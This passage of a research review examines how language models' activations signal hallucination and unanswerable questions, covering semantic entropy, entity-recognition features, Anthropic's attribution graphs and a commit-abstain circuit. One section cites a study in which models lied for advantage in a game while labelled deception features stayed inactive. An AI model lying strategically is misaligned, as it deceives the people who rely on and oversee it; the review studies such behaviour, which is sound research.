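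A calibrated base model's right and wrong answers differ on average, because the wrong ones come more often from questions on which its samples disagree. Confidence therefore partly separates right answers from wrong ones, but a calibrated model still makes confident errors. If it is 90% confident on each of 1,000 questions, about 100 of its answers will be wrong, and its confidence won't distinguish them from the rest.

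### Agreement between repeated answers

Semantic entropy, the measure behind the AUROC of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported in 2024, turns disagreement into a warning. The method samples several answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If seven out of ten answers about sotorasib name KRAS G12C and three name G12D, the entropy is 0.61 nats. If all ten name the same variant, the entropy is zero, whether the variant is right or wrong.

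Later researchers have adapted the method. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from activations, which avoids generating many answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) checks longer replies one claim at a time. It generates 25 replies to the same prompt and uses a second model to judge whether each supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

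Methods that rely on disagreement between samples cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that, depending on the dataset, between 39% and 99% of questions that led to a hallucination produced samples that all agreed. The highest figure was for summaries of financial documents. Token probabilities still gave some warning in most datasets, but between 21% and 56% of these unanimous errors looked more certain than a typical correct answer.

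### What activations add to other signs of error

A probe that predicts errors well may rely on information also available outside the model, such as the difficulty of the question. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore measured how much activations improve a predictor that already uses the answer's identity, form and text, the prompt, and confidence signals including token probabilities and agreement between samples. They added the score from a probe on the activations and compared the AUROC with and without this score on the same test questions.

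In one of two cybersecurity tasks, a model had to name the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and the error to detect was a nonexistent number. The other task was a multiple-choice test.

| Model and task | Baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
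| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Activations alone gave an AUROC of 0.944 but added almost nothing here. However, the catalogue task left little room for improvement, because the same numbers could appear in training and test data, and for Qwen the number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983.

On multiple choice, the more informative test, activations alone did better than the whole baseline, and adding them to the baseline helped both models. The baseline at first left out the explanations Llama wrote after choosing an option. Including them reduced Llama's gain from 0.060 to 0.039, which is still clearly above zero. Activations therefore contain some information about errors that these other signals lack, at least in two fairly small models answering cybersecurity questions.

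Probes do best on clear-cut cases. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a probe used activations from before the model began its answer. It separated questions the model knew from those it got wrong in all eight attempts, with an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length and the popularity of the subject predicted the difference only slightly better than chance. The test left out questions that the model sometimes got right, which are presumably harder to classify.

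The advantage of probes shrinks when they are compared with predictors that use information about difficulty. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points at most over the best predictor based on the prompt, and did slightly worse on questions about obscure subjects. The paper gives a good reason to expect this. A model's own computation produces its refusals, so its activations must contain their cause. But whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent how its answer relates to the world. This would also help explain why detectors struggle with associated errors, where a strong but false association produces the answer.

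### The claim about deception features

Alexander claims that deception features are active while a model hallucinates. If correct, this would be evidence of a more specific signal, since it would suggest that the model represents its answer as something like a lie. But Alexander does not describe the experiment or identify the features, and related studies give the claim little support.

Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, compared how Llama-2 models processed right and wrong answers to the same question. For example, one question asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and the wrong answer was that watermelons grow in your stomach. Correct answers changed the model's final vector more than wrong ones did. In one of the models, the direction associated with wrong answers corresponded partly to the tokens "False" and "false". Duan and colleagues describe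 this as awareness of hallucination. However, they supplied both answers, so the result concerns how a model processes a false answer it is given. The model's internal state could be different when it generates one itself.

A feature's label can also be misleading. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) examined models that lied to gain an advantage in a game. Features automatically labelled as related to "deception" were rarely active during the lies, and steering more than 100 such features did not prevent the lying. If these features are often inactive during real deception, their activity during a hallucination would not show that the model is deceiving anyone.

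*Ghost Tracks* suggests a simpler difference in its preliminary results, where one feature usually dominated when a model gave a factual answer, but several candidate features were active with none clearly dominant when it hallucinated. This fits Alexander's view that the model is guessing, but it doesn't require the model to represent the guess as a lie. To test whether the model does so, researchers would have to compare the same deception features during hallucinations, correct answers and openly fictional stories, then suppress them and see whether the hallucinations changed.

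## Recognising known names and declining by default

Recall and copying help a model find the right answer, but neither stops it from answering when it lacks the information. Yet assistants often decline questions about people they have never read about. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a likely cause in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant. The model seems to decline every question by default, and recognising the subject turns that default off. This is the best candidate so far for the kind of mechanism that Scott Logic thought did not exist.

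### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

The researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude did not recognise the name and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure called that. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without presenting it as a question to an assistant, it continued with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess for a text predictor.

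The researchers traced the difference with attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in a companion paper. The method relies on a replacement model, which approximates the original using features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For a single prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how much each one raised or lowered the activity of other features and the score of the next token.

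The graph for the Batkin question contained two competing paths. In one, features related to sport activated features that favour naming a sport. The other path was stronger and made the model begin with "I apologize". It ran through a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or admits that it lacks information.

Features that respond to almost any conversation between a person and an assistant directly activated the "can't answer" features, so the model seems inclined to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this inclination. They received input from the separate tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a feature for first names in general, so they too may be active whenever a name appears, unless something suppresses them.

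When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, which in turn inhibited the "can't answer" features. All of the latter were weaker than in the Batkin prompt, or inactive. As a rough formula,

$$\text{inclination to decline} = \text{default} + \text{unfamiliar name} - \text{recognition}$$

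Suppose the default adds 3 to a total, a name adds 2, and the model declines if the total is above 4. The model does not recognise Batkin, so the total stays at 5 and it declines. Recognising Jordan subtracts 5, so the total falls to 0 and the model answers. These numbers are invented, and real features do not combine so neatly.

The researchers then changed the features to see whether the replies changed. When they activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named sports apparently at random, including chess. Suppressing the same features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The random choice of sport shows that this circuit is separate from recall, because the known-answer features removed an obstacle to answering but did not supply a fact.

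### A familiar name without the facts

The researchers also found a case in which the circuit failed without their interference. When they asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers who developed the tracing method, the model's response was that it could not confidently name one.

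Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active in the Karpathy prompt, though less so than in the Jordan prompt, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Suppressing them strongly enough made the "can't answer" features more active and led the model to decline. In the Batson prompt, none of the known-answer features were active. Activating them made the model invent an answer, and stronger activation increased the effect.

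In the invented numbers above, partly recognising Karpathy might subtract 2. The total would then be 3, which is too low for the model to decline, even though it cannot recall any paper he wrote. The circuit appears to respond mainly to how familiar a name is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has learned a particular fact about that person. Familiarity works well for Jordan and basketball, because training text that mentions Jordan often enough for the model to recognise him almost certainly also mentions his sport. Text that names a researcher is much less likely to include the titles of their papers.

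Once the model had failed to decline, the rest of its answer was a sensible guess, since Karpathy is known for work on deep learning. The answer therefore resembles associated errors, which are false answers built on real knowledge of the subject. Refusal tuning did little to prevent these errors, and Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the activations behind them, which varied too much for the model to learn a consistent pattern. Detached errors, by contrast, formed a distinct cluster, and an unfamiliar name may be part of what they have in common.

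The paper Claude wrongly attributed to Karpathy is also the closest example so far to Scott Logic's picture falling off its hook. On Anthropic's account, a mechanism normally keeps Claude from inventing facts about people, and it failed here because Karpathy's name was only partly familiar. This could arguably be called a malfunction, whereas a base model that answers "Pickleball" has no such mechanism to fail.

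Some results did not fit this account. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline, although those features supposedly make declining more likely. The interventions that worked generally needed strengths far above the features' activations in the original prompts. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen review work by several organisations that rebuilt the attribution graph method. They compare a graph to an execution trace, because it follows the steps of one computation and does not directly reveal the general procedure behind it. Researchers sometimes cannot trace the important paths because the features do not capture parts of the computation. The organisations reproduced many of the original findings on various behaviours, though their results in smaller models were often less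 striking.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found features that distinguish known from unknown names in Gemma 2 models. They asked base models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

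They then recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's score for unknown names was

$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

where $f$ is the share of names on which the feature was active. For example, a feature that was active on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.6. The researchers calculated this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and selected the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that responded only to obscure songs would therefore have failed. They selected a known-name feature in the same way.

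The two features seem to respond to quite specific knowledge. The film title "12 Angry Men" activated the known-name feature, while "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name feature. The same happened with the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" and an invented "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name feature was also active more often on songs released after the model's training.

Gemma's assistant version has learned to decline some questions it cannot answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter assistant 100 questions about unknown entities while steering it with the features they had found in the base model. Steering with the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly every question. Steering with the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player whom it declined to discuss without steering.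 The effects were weaker in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Another test altered the assistant's weights so that no component could add anything along the unknown-name direction. The assistant then declined far less often. This is better evidence than steering that the direction matters, because it removes something from the assistant's computation instead of adding to it.

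The features also affected recall. Some attention heads in Gemma extract a requested fact from the vector at the entity's name, as in the account by Geva and colleagues. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, even when the name was well known, and steering with the known-name feature increased it. Such features could therefore help determine both whether a model answers and whether it retrieves the fact it needs to answer.

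Other researchers have found similar information by different methods. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) labelled entities as seen or unseen using the pretraining text rather than the model's answers. A linear probe scored above 90% at telling the two apart in models with more than 2 billion parameters, and worked best just before the middle layers. It did worst on questions about where people live or come from, possibly because many of the invented names happened to occur in the training text. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder looked for directions linked to inventing facts about unknown entities, and found that steering along them also changed what models did.

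### Recognising a name without declining

A model may recognise that a name is unfamiliar and answer anyway. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested 12 assistant models from four families on the names of 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. The invented names were plausible in Polish and about as long in tokens as the real ones. In all four families, probes separated real names from invented ones using activations from before the answer began.

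In models adapted to Polish, the familiarity score also rose with the number of times people had viewed the entity's Wikipedia page. The average rank correlation in each of these models was between 0.28 and 0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. In the other models it was 0.11 at most. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. Familiarity seems to vary by degree and to depend on the text a model was trained on.

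But only one of the 12 models, Gemma-4-12B, declined questions it could not answer. Qwen3-14B separated real from invented names too, yet it answered confidently throughout and was right only 16% of the time even about the most popular tenth of the entities. Recognising names therefore does not prevent hallucination by itself. It has to be connected to declining, and that connection presumably comes largely from post-training.

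Brzezinka found a partial connection between familiarity scores and declining to answer in the unmodified Gemma-4-12B. Of 42 well-known athletes, the seven it declined to discuss mostly had low familiarity scores, and one measure separated them from the rest with an AUROC of 0.955. Among obscure and invented athletes, familiarity scores hardly predicted which questions it declined. Steering the model by adding or subtracting a familiarity direction at one layer had a much larger effect. It could raise the share of declined questions from 24% to 100% for well-known entities and lower it from 73% to zero for unknown ones.

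Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a wider gap in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 assistant. They asked it 50 questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer onwards. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things.

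Names like "Norlandia" sound invented, so the probe might have detected little more than that. However, the output of one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. The activations therefore probably contain information about how much the model has learned about an entity.

Galeone and colleagues had trouble using this information to make the model decline. Amplifying one feature that responded to unrecognised names, by up to 50 times, did not make the model decline more often. Switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished invented from real things had no effect either. Adding the average difference between activations for invented and real entities made the model decline less often.

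Galeone and colleagues then built a refusal direction, which favours opening words such as "No" and "cannot", and measured its angle to two directions that detect invented entities. The cosine of the angle is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.12 for one and −0.06 for the other, so both were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. They conclude that detecting an unknown entity and declining to discuss it are largely separate computations.

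The angle is weaker evidence for this than the failed interventions. The two detection directions were nearly perpendicular, although both worked almost perfectly. Another model, Llama 3.2 1B, had a similar cosine of 0.20 but declined every question about invented entities. Galeone and colleagues warn that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. Even the small positive cosines may come from how they built the directions, since the refusal direction and the first detection direction both favour "I" over "The".

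Steering worked better when Galeone and colleagues combined the directions by turning the first detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal. The model then declined 73% of questions about obviously invented entities, up from 40%, and 60% of questions about less obvious inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora, up from 13%. It wrongly declined one of 55 questions about real things.

### Whether the model uses the feature

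Most of the evidence that recognition features cause declining comes from steering. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) argue that this evidence shows only that researchers can control a behaviour through a feature. The model may ordinarily produce the behaviour in some other way.

Che and Li first repeated the experiment by Ferrando and colleagues with 400 new questions about unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-name feature raised the share that Gemma declined from 33% to 79%. They used another language model to classify the replies, after checking its labels against those of two people. The original method, which searched replies for phrases typical of declining, would have put the steered share at 92%.

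Steering of this strength adds a vector about twice as long as the residual stream. It raised the unknown-name feature to about 118, although the feature's value at the last token of a name normally had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. Che and Li therefore compared 118 with a more ordinary value, higher than about 95% of those in an earlier set of questions. They changed the feature only at the last token of the name.

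| Value of the unknown-name feature | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its usual range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, as in the published steering | 49.0% |

The ordinary value changed the result by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The extreme value raised it by 12 points, far less than the 46 points in the repeated experiment. That experiment also steered every later token of the prompt, which may explain much of the difference.

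Che and Li tested the known-name feature by asking about the same thing under two names, such as the video game Battlefield Play4Free and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name than with the rare one. Copying the whole vector at the name's token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so that vector held nearly all the relevant information. Copying only the known-name feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

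### Installation, removal and rescue

For declining itself, Che and Li matched questions about known entities with questions of the same type about unknown ones. They define three tests, all of which use values that a feature takes on real prompts:

1. **Installation** copies the feature's value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question. If the feature is sufficient to cause declining, the model should now decline the known-entity question about as often as the other one.
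2. **Removal** copies the value in the opposite direction. If declining depends on the feature, the model should now decline the unknown-entity question less often.
3. **Rescue** begins with an edit in an earlier layer that makes the model decline less often. The researchers then restore the feature in a later layer and leave the earlier edit in place. If declining returns, the earlier edit must have worked partly through the feature.

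Let $D_k$ and $D_u$ be the shares of known-entity and unknown-entity questions that the model normally declines, and let a star mark the share after an edit. The first two scores are

$$\text{installation} = \frac{D_k^* - D_k}{D_u - D_k} \qquad\qquad \text{removal} = \frac{D_u - D_u^*}{D_u - D_k}$$

A score of 1 means the feature accounts for the whole natural difference, and 0 means it accounts for none. The rescue score is the fraction of the earlier edit's effect that restoring the feature reverses.

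In 148 matched pairs, Gemma declined 30.4% of questions about known entities and 58.1% of questions about unknown ones, a difference of 27.7 points. Installing the unknown-name feature raised the rate for known entities by 3.4 points, for a score of 0.12. Installing the known-name feature gave a score of 0.05. Removing the unknown-name feature gave a score of 0.07, and removing the known-name feature gave 0.20. Che and Li did not run the rescue test on these features.

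The confidence intervals of all four scores include zero, so the features may have no natural effect on declining. But the interval for installing the unknown-name feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so that feature could account for as much as a third of the difference. The data do rule out a single feature that accounts for nearly all of it.

A weak result could also mean that the tests are not sensitive enough. To check this, Che and Li derived a direction for refusing on instruction from pairs of prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse. Setting this direction to its average value in the refusal prompts raised refusals by 29 percentage points on new prompts, so a change within the natural range can have a large effect.

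A second check used 147 features that help Pythia-70M, a very small model, with grammatical agreement, such as choosing "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". As a group, the features scored 0.95 for installation, 0.95 for removal and 0.88 for rescue. With a different method of writing the values into the model, installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56, so the scores depend partly on how researchers make the edit.

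### Broader directions in Llama and Gemma

A sparse autoencoder may split one concept among many features, each of which would have little effect alone. Che and Li therefore also tested a broader direction, the difference between a model's average activations for known and unknown entities. They used 400 pairs of questions for Llama 3.1 8B and the same 148 pairs as before for Gemma.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
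|---|---|---|
| Known entity, declined normally | 30.0% | 30.4% |
| Known entity, declined after installation | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Unknown entity, declined normally | 74.8% | 58.1% |
| Unknown entity, declined after removal | 71.8% | 41.2% |
| Installation score | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Removal score | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Rescue score | 0.26 | 0.09 |

In Llama, adding the direction was almost enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on unknown entities, but removing it made little difference. This can happen when several parts of a model carry the same information, because any one of them can produce the behaviour and the others remain if one is removed. In Gemma, removing the direction had more effect than adding it, as one might expect when several parts have to act together.

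These explanations are tentative. If Llama's direction were one of several interchangeable signals, restoring it after an earlier edit should have recovered most of the lost declining, but it recovered only about a quarter. Che and Li also mention that later parts of a model can compensate when researchers disable an earlier part. This might explain both Llama's low removal score and the weak rescues.

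Removing their refusal direction at one token of one layer reduced refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every token and layer reduced them by 45. A direction that clearly matters can therefore look almost irrelevant when researchers remove it in only one place. The same may be true of the unknown-name feature, because Ferrando and colleagues greatly reduced declining when they blocked its direction throughout the model. But blocking it everywhere could also have damaged other information along that direction, so the two results are hard to compare exactly.

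### Signs of a distributed mechanism

Some part of each model must respond differently to known and unknown entities. Llama declined 75% of questions about unknown entities and 30% of questions about known ones, although the questions had the same form. Che and Li's results therefore cast doubt on the safeguard's proposed location but not on its existence. The safeguard often fails, at least in Gemma, which answered about two-thirds of the larger set of questions about unknown entities.

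Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* also found that one feature was not enough, in a much larger reasoning model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best recognition feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it did not improve the model's choice of when to decline.

Switching off 200 features together had a much larger effect than switching off 200 random features, but it made the model hallucinate more. For known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct answers fell from 8% to zero. Even without the change, the model was wrong about these supposedly known entities most of the time, so we can learn little from the experiment about how it behaves when it has the facts. Vicentino warns that a larger effect than random features is not enough to show that features help a model decide when to answer.

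A smaller experiment, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, repeated the Batkin and Jordan comparison in Gemma's base model. The model showed no tendency to decline, as expected before post-training. It gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8% for Jordan and 3.4% for Batkin. Adding all 4,697 features active only for Jordan to the Batkin prompt, at twice their original strength, raised the probability of "basketball" to 12.5%, making it the most likely answer. At five times their original strength, the probability fell to 1.6% because such a large change disrupted the model's computation.

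Many of those features may represent basketball, so adding them does not isolate recognition. Switching them off in the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 points, but switching off the same number of random features lowered it by nearly as much. In the same experiment, 106 features were active for Jordan, Obama and Einstein but not for invented people, and switching those off had almost no effect on the answer. This suggests that recognition in Gemma is spread over many features, though the method may instead have split a simpler mechanism into many parts.

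Che and Li did not test Claude. The Anthropic researchers changed groups of features, and a group may account for more of the natural difference than either of the single features tested in Gemma. But Che and Li's objection still applies to the Anthropic interventions, since most used strengths far above the natural range. It applies less to the attribution graphs, which trace the influence of features at their values in the original prompts, including how recognition of Jordan inhibits the "can't answer" features. However, the graphs rely on a replacement model that only approximates Claude.

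## How a model settles between answering and abstaining

Testing one feature at a time, as Che and Li did, is a poor way to find a mechanism spread over many parts of a model. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead measured how strongly a model favours answering over abstaining just before its first token, then traced that preference back to attention heads and MLP layers. They argue that answering an unanswerable question is a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the model answers despite containing signs that it should abstain.

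### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 words that begin an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know". They treated every other token as the beginning of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

$$\Delta = \max_{c \in C} z_c - \max_{a \in A} z_a$$

where $z$ is a token's logit, $A$ is the set of 17 abstention words and $C$ is the rest of the vocabulary. A positive margin means that the top token begins an answer. The sign of the margin matched the model's full reply 97.6% of the time.

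In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on a question with no known answer. Since softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities, the best answer token was $e^{3.25}$, or about 26, times as probable as the best abstention token. The model always took the top token, so it answered. Its later layers had lowered the margin, but they would have had to lower it by another 3.25 for the model to abstain.

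The study tested ten assistant models, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three datasets. Half of the questions in each dataset were answerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are ones that nobody can answer, such as those about unsolved problems. In SQuAD 2.0, they come with a passage that does not contain the answer, and in MuSiQue, they lack a document that the model needs for one step of its reasoning.

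The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. The models made the opposite error about as often, declining about 29% of the questions they could have answered. Overly weak abstention therefore explains only about half of the mistakes.

### Splitting the margin among components

Heads and MLP layers all add their output to the residual stream, so the margin is approximately a sum of their contributions:

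$$\Delta = \kappa + \sum_k v_k, \qquad v_k = (u_c - u_a) \cdot h_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the output of component $k$, $u_c$ and $u_a$ are the directions that raise the logits of the best answer token and the best abstention token, respectively, and $\kappa$ is the remainder. A positive $v_k$ favours answering.

One KUQ question asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered "Yes". The table breaks down the model's margin using the 20 largest contributions from the components that the study later identified as important.

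| Source | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| MLP layer 19 | +8.27 |
| Other listed components that favoured answering | +4.35 |
| Listed components that favoured abstention | −8.09 |
| Everything else in the model | +3.41 |
| Total | +7.94 |

A single MLP layer outweighed all the listed components that favoured abstention. The dataset labels this question unanswerable, but "yes" is arguably a reasonable answer.

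The study's other detailed case has a similar problem. Ministral 3B was given a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and was asked whose key figures returned to parliament. It replied that Labour's had not returned, which corrects the question's premise, but the study counts this as a failure to abstain. Some of the 27% may therefore not be hallucinations.

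In the Scottish case, the 20 listed components together contributed −5.22, but the margin was +1.37. The rest of the model must have contributed about +6.6, so the listed components do not explain why the model answered.

### Gates under opposite pressures

A component can make a large contribution without helping to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, because its contribution may be the same for both. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each of 72 to 87 promising candidates per model a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained the gates in three stages:

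1. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those values, they continued training while pushing every gate towards 1. They called a component abstention-promoting if its gate stayed below 0.5.
3. They returned to the values from the first stage and pushed every gate towards 0. They called a component answer-promoting if its gate stayed above 0.5.

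If a component's gate followed the pressure both times, that component made little difference. The remaining components form what the paper calls the commit-abstain circuit. The researchers kept only components that received the same label in at least eight of ten training runs. The circuit contained a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLP layers, and its contributions alone gave the margin the right sign in 88.4% of cases.

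Components that promote answering tended to come earlier in the model than those that promote abstention. On average, contributions favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers, even on questions that the model eventually declined. The margin in favour of answering then fell sharply on those questions, but it kept rising for longer on unanswerable questions that the model answered. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push towards abstention often comes too late and is too weak. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the average positions of the two groups of components differed by only 2% of the model's depth.

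The training objective rewards gates for separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so unsurprisingly, the method found in every model components that help or hinder this separation. The order of the layers is more informative because it is not part of the objective.

### Removing and amplifying the circuit

If the labels describe what the components do, removing answer-promoting ones should make a model abstain more often. On new questions, the opposite happened:

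| Components removed | Switched from abstaining to answering | Switched from answering to abstaining | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Answer-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

Removing the same number of random components lowered the AUROC by only 0.069, so the answer-promoting components matter more than most. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model needs these components to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

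The way the method assigns labels suggests a more specific explanation. A label depends mainly on the difference between a component's average contributions to the two kinds of question:

$$\text{diff}_k = \text{mean } v_k \text{ (answerable)} - \text{mean } v_k \text{ (unanswerable)}$$

The label is "abstention-promoting" if the difference is negative and "answer-promoting" if it is positive. In the table below, the first example comes from the paper's appendix and the second is invented.

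| Mean on answerable questions | Mean on unanswerable questions | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |
| 0 | −2 | +2 | Answer-promoting |

The component in the top row always favours answering, yet the method labels it abstention-promoting. The component in the bottom row favours abstention only when a question is unanswerable, as a good safeguard should, yet the method labels it answer-promoting. If the answer-promoting group contains many components like this, removing the group would produce more answers and a lower AUROC, as the experiment found.

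The effects of amplifying components fit their labels better. Making answer-promoting components up to three times as strong reduced the share of answerable questions that models declined from 32.0% to 21.0%, but raised the share of unanswerable questions that they answered from 29.6% to 41.8%. Amplifying abstention-promoting components raised the first share to 41.5% and lowered the second to 19.7%. The total number of errors stayed almost the same both times, so amplification changed how often models answered without making them better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

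Nguyen and colleagues also amplified components by factors of up to 1,000. Amplifying answer-promoting components almost eliminated wrongful abstention, but amplifying abstention-promoting ones never eliminated unsupported answers. They attribute this difference to an intrinsically weak abstention signal. However, only 17 words count as abstentions, so if extreme amplification makes a model produce nonsense, it will almost always count as an answer. The same bias could explain some of the extra "answers" after components were removed.

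### A classifier that reads the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network that uses the contributions of the circuit's components to decide whether a question is answerable. The table compares this network with the model's own preference (the sign of the margin) on new questions.

| | Sign of the margin | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 69.2% | 81.4% |
| Answerable questions declined | 32.0% | 12.7% |
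| Unanswerable questions answered | 29.6% | about 24.5% |

The last figure for the classifier can be calculated from the other two, because half the questions were answerable. Most of the 12.2-percentage-point improvement therefore came from declining fewer answerable questions, and unsupported answers fell by only about a sixth.

A similar classifier that read random components from outside the circuit made 69.4% of decisions correctly, so the circuit's components contain unusually useful information. But the gain was 22 percentage points on KUQ, compared with 8 on SQuAD 2.0 and 7 on MuSiQue. Questions about the future or unsolved problems may be recognisable from their wording. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that surface wording revealed most of what a probe could detect in SelfAware, another dataset on which Nguyen and colleagues tested their classifier. SQuAD 2.0 is a harder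 test, because people wrote its unanswerable questions to look answerable.

### Control and knowledge

An AUROC above chance shows that a model's activations contain some information about whether questions are answerable, but not that they contain it for every question. Some of the unanswerable questions a model answers may be ones it failed to recognise as unanswerable, which would be a failure of knowledge. The classifier still accepted about a quarter of the unanswerable questions, so the circuit's signals may often be missing or misleading.

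*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) provides more direct evidence for a failure of control, because the models it studied write out their reasoning. One problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the per-minute price only for minutes after the sixteenth. Models often wrote that the initial price was missing, then assumed one and gave an exact total. When Qwen3-4B noted in its reasoning that a premise was missing, it still answered more than 40% of the time.

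A two-sentence instruction to answer if it could and abstain otherwise raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on unanswerable questions from 47.0% to 74.8%. Li and Gu then trained the model, without this instruction, to imitate a copy of itself that had it. Ten training steps on just the payphone problem, which was missing a price, raised the success rate on unanswerable questions to 86.1%, while the rate on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. When they restored the price and repeated the training, the success rate on unanswerable questions was 45.8%.

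The test included questions on history and advanced science, and a payphone problem cannot teach a model which of those questions lack an answer. The model must therefore already have been able to recognise many of the unanswerable ones. This fits the view of Nguyen and colleagues, although Li and Gu did not test the circuit itself.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found a similar gap with impossible tasks in mathematics and programming. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model may answer 0. In 11 models, a single direction in the activations separated possible from impossible tasks with an average AUROC of 0.939, before the model produced any tokens. Steering along such directions changed whether models said a task was impossible, especially in Mistral-7B, while random directions had much less effect.

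Comparing a probe with a model's replies can exaggerate the gap between what the model represents and what it does. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's replies flagged only 45.1% of the hazardous cases. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the share flagged depends on how readily the model calls a case hazardous, while AUROC does not depend on any single cutoff. The logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues had already shown that a badly placed cutoff can hide much of a model's ability to tell cases apart.

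### Different reasons to abstain

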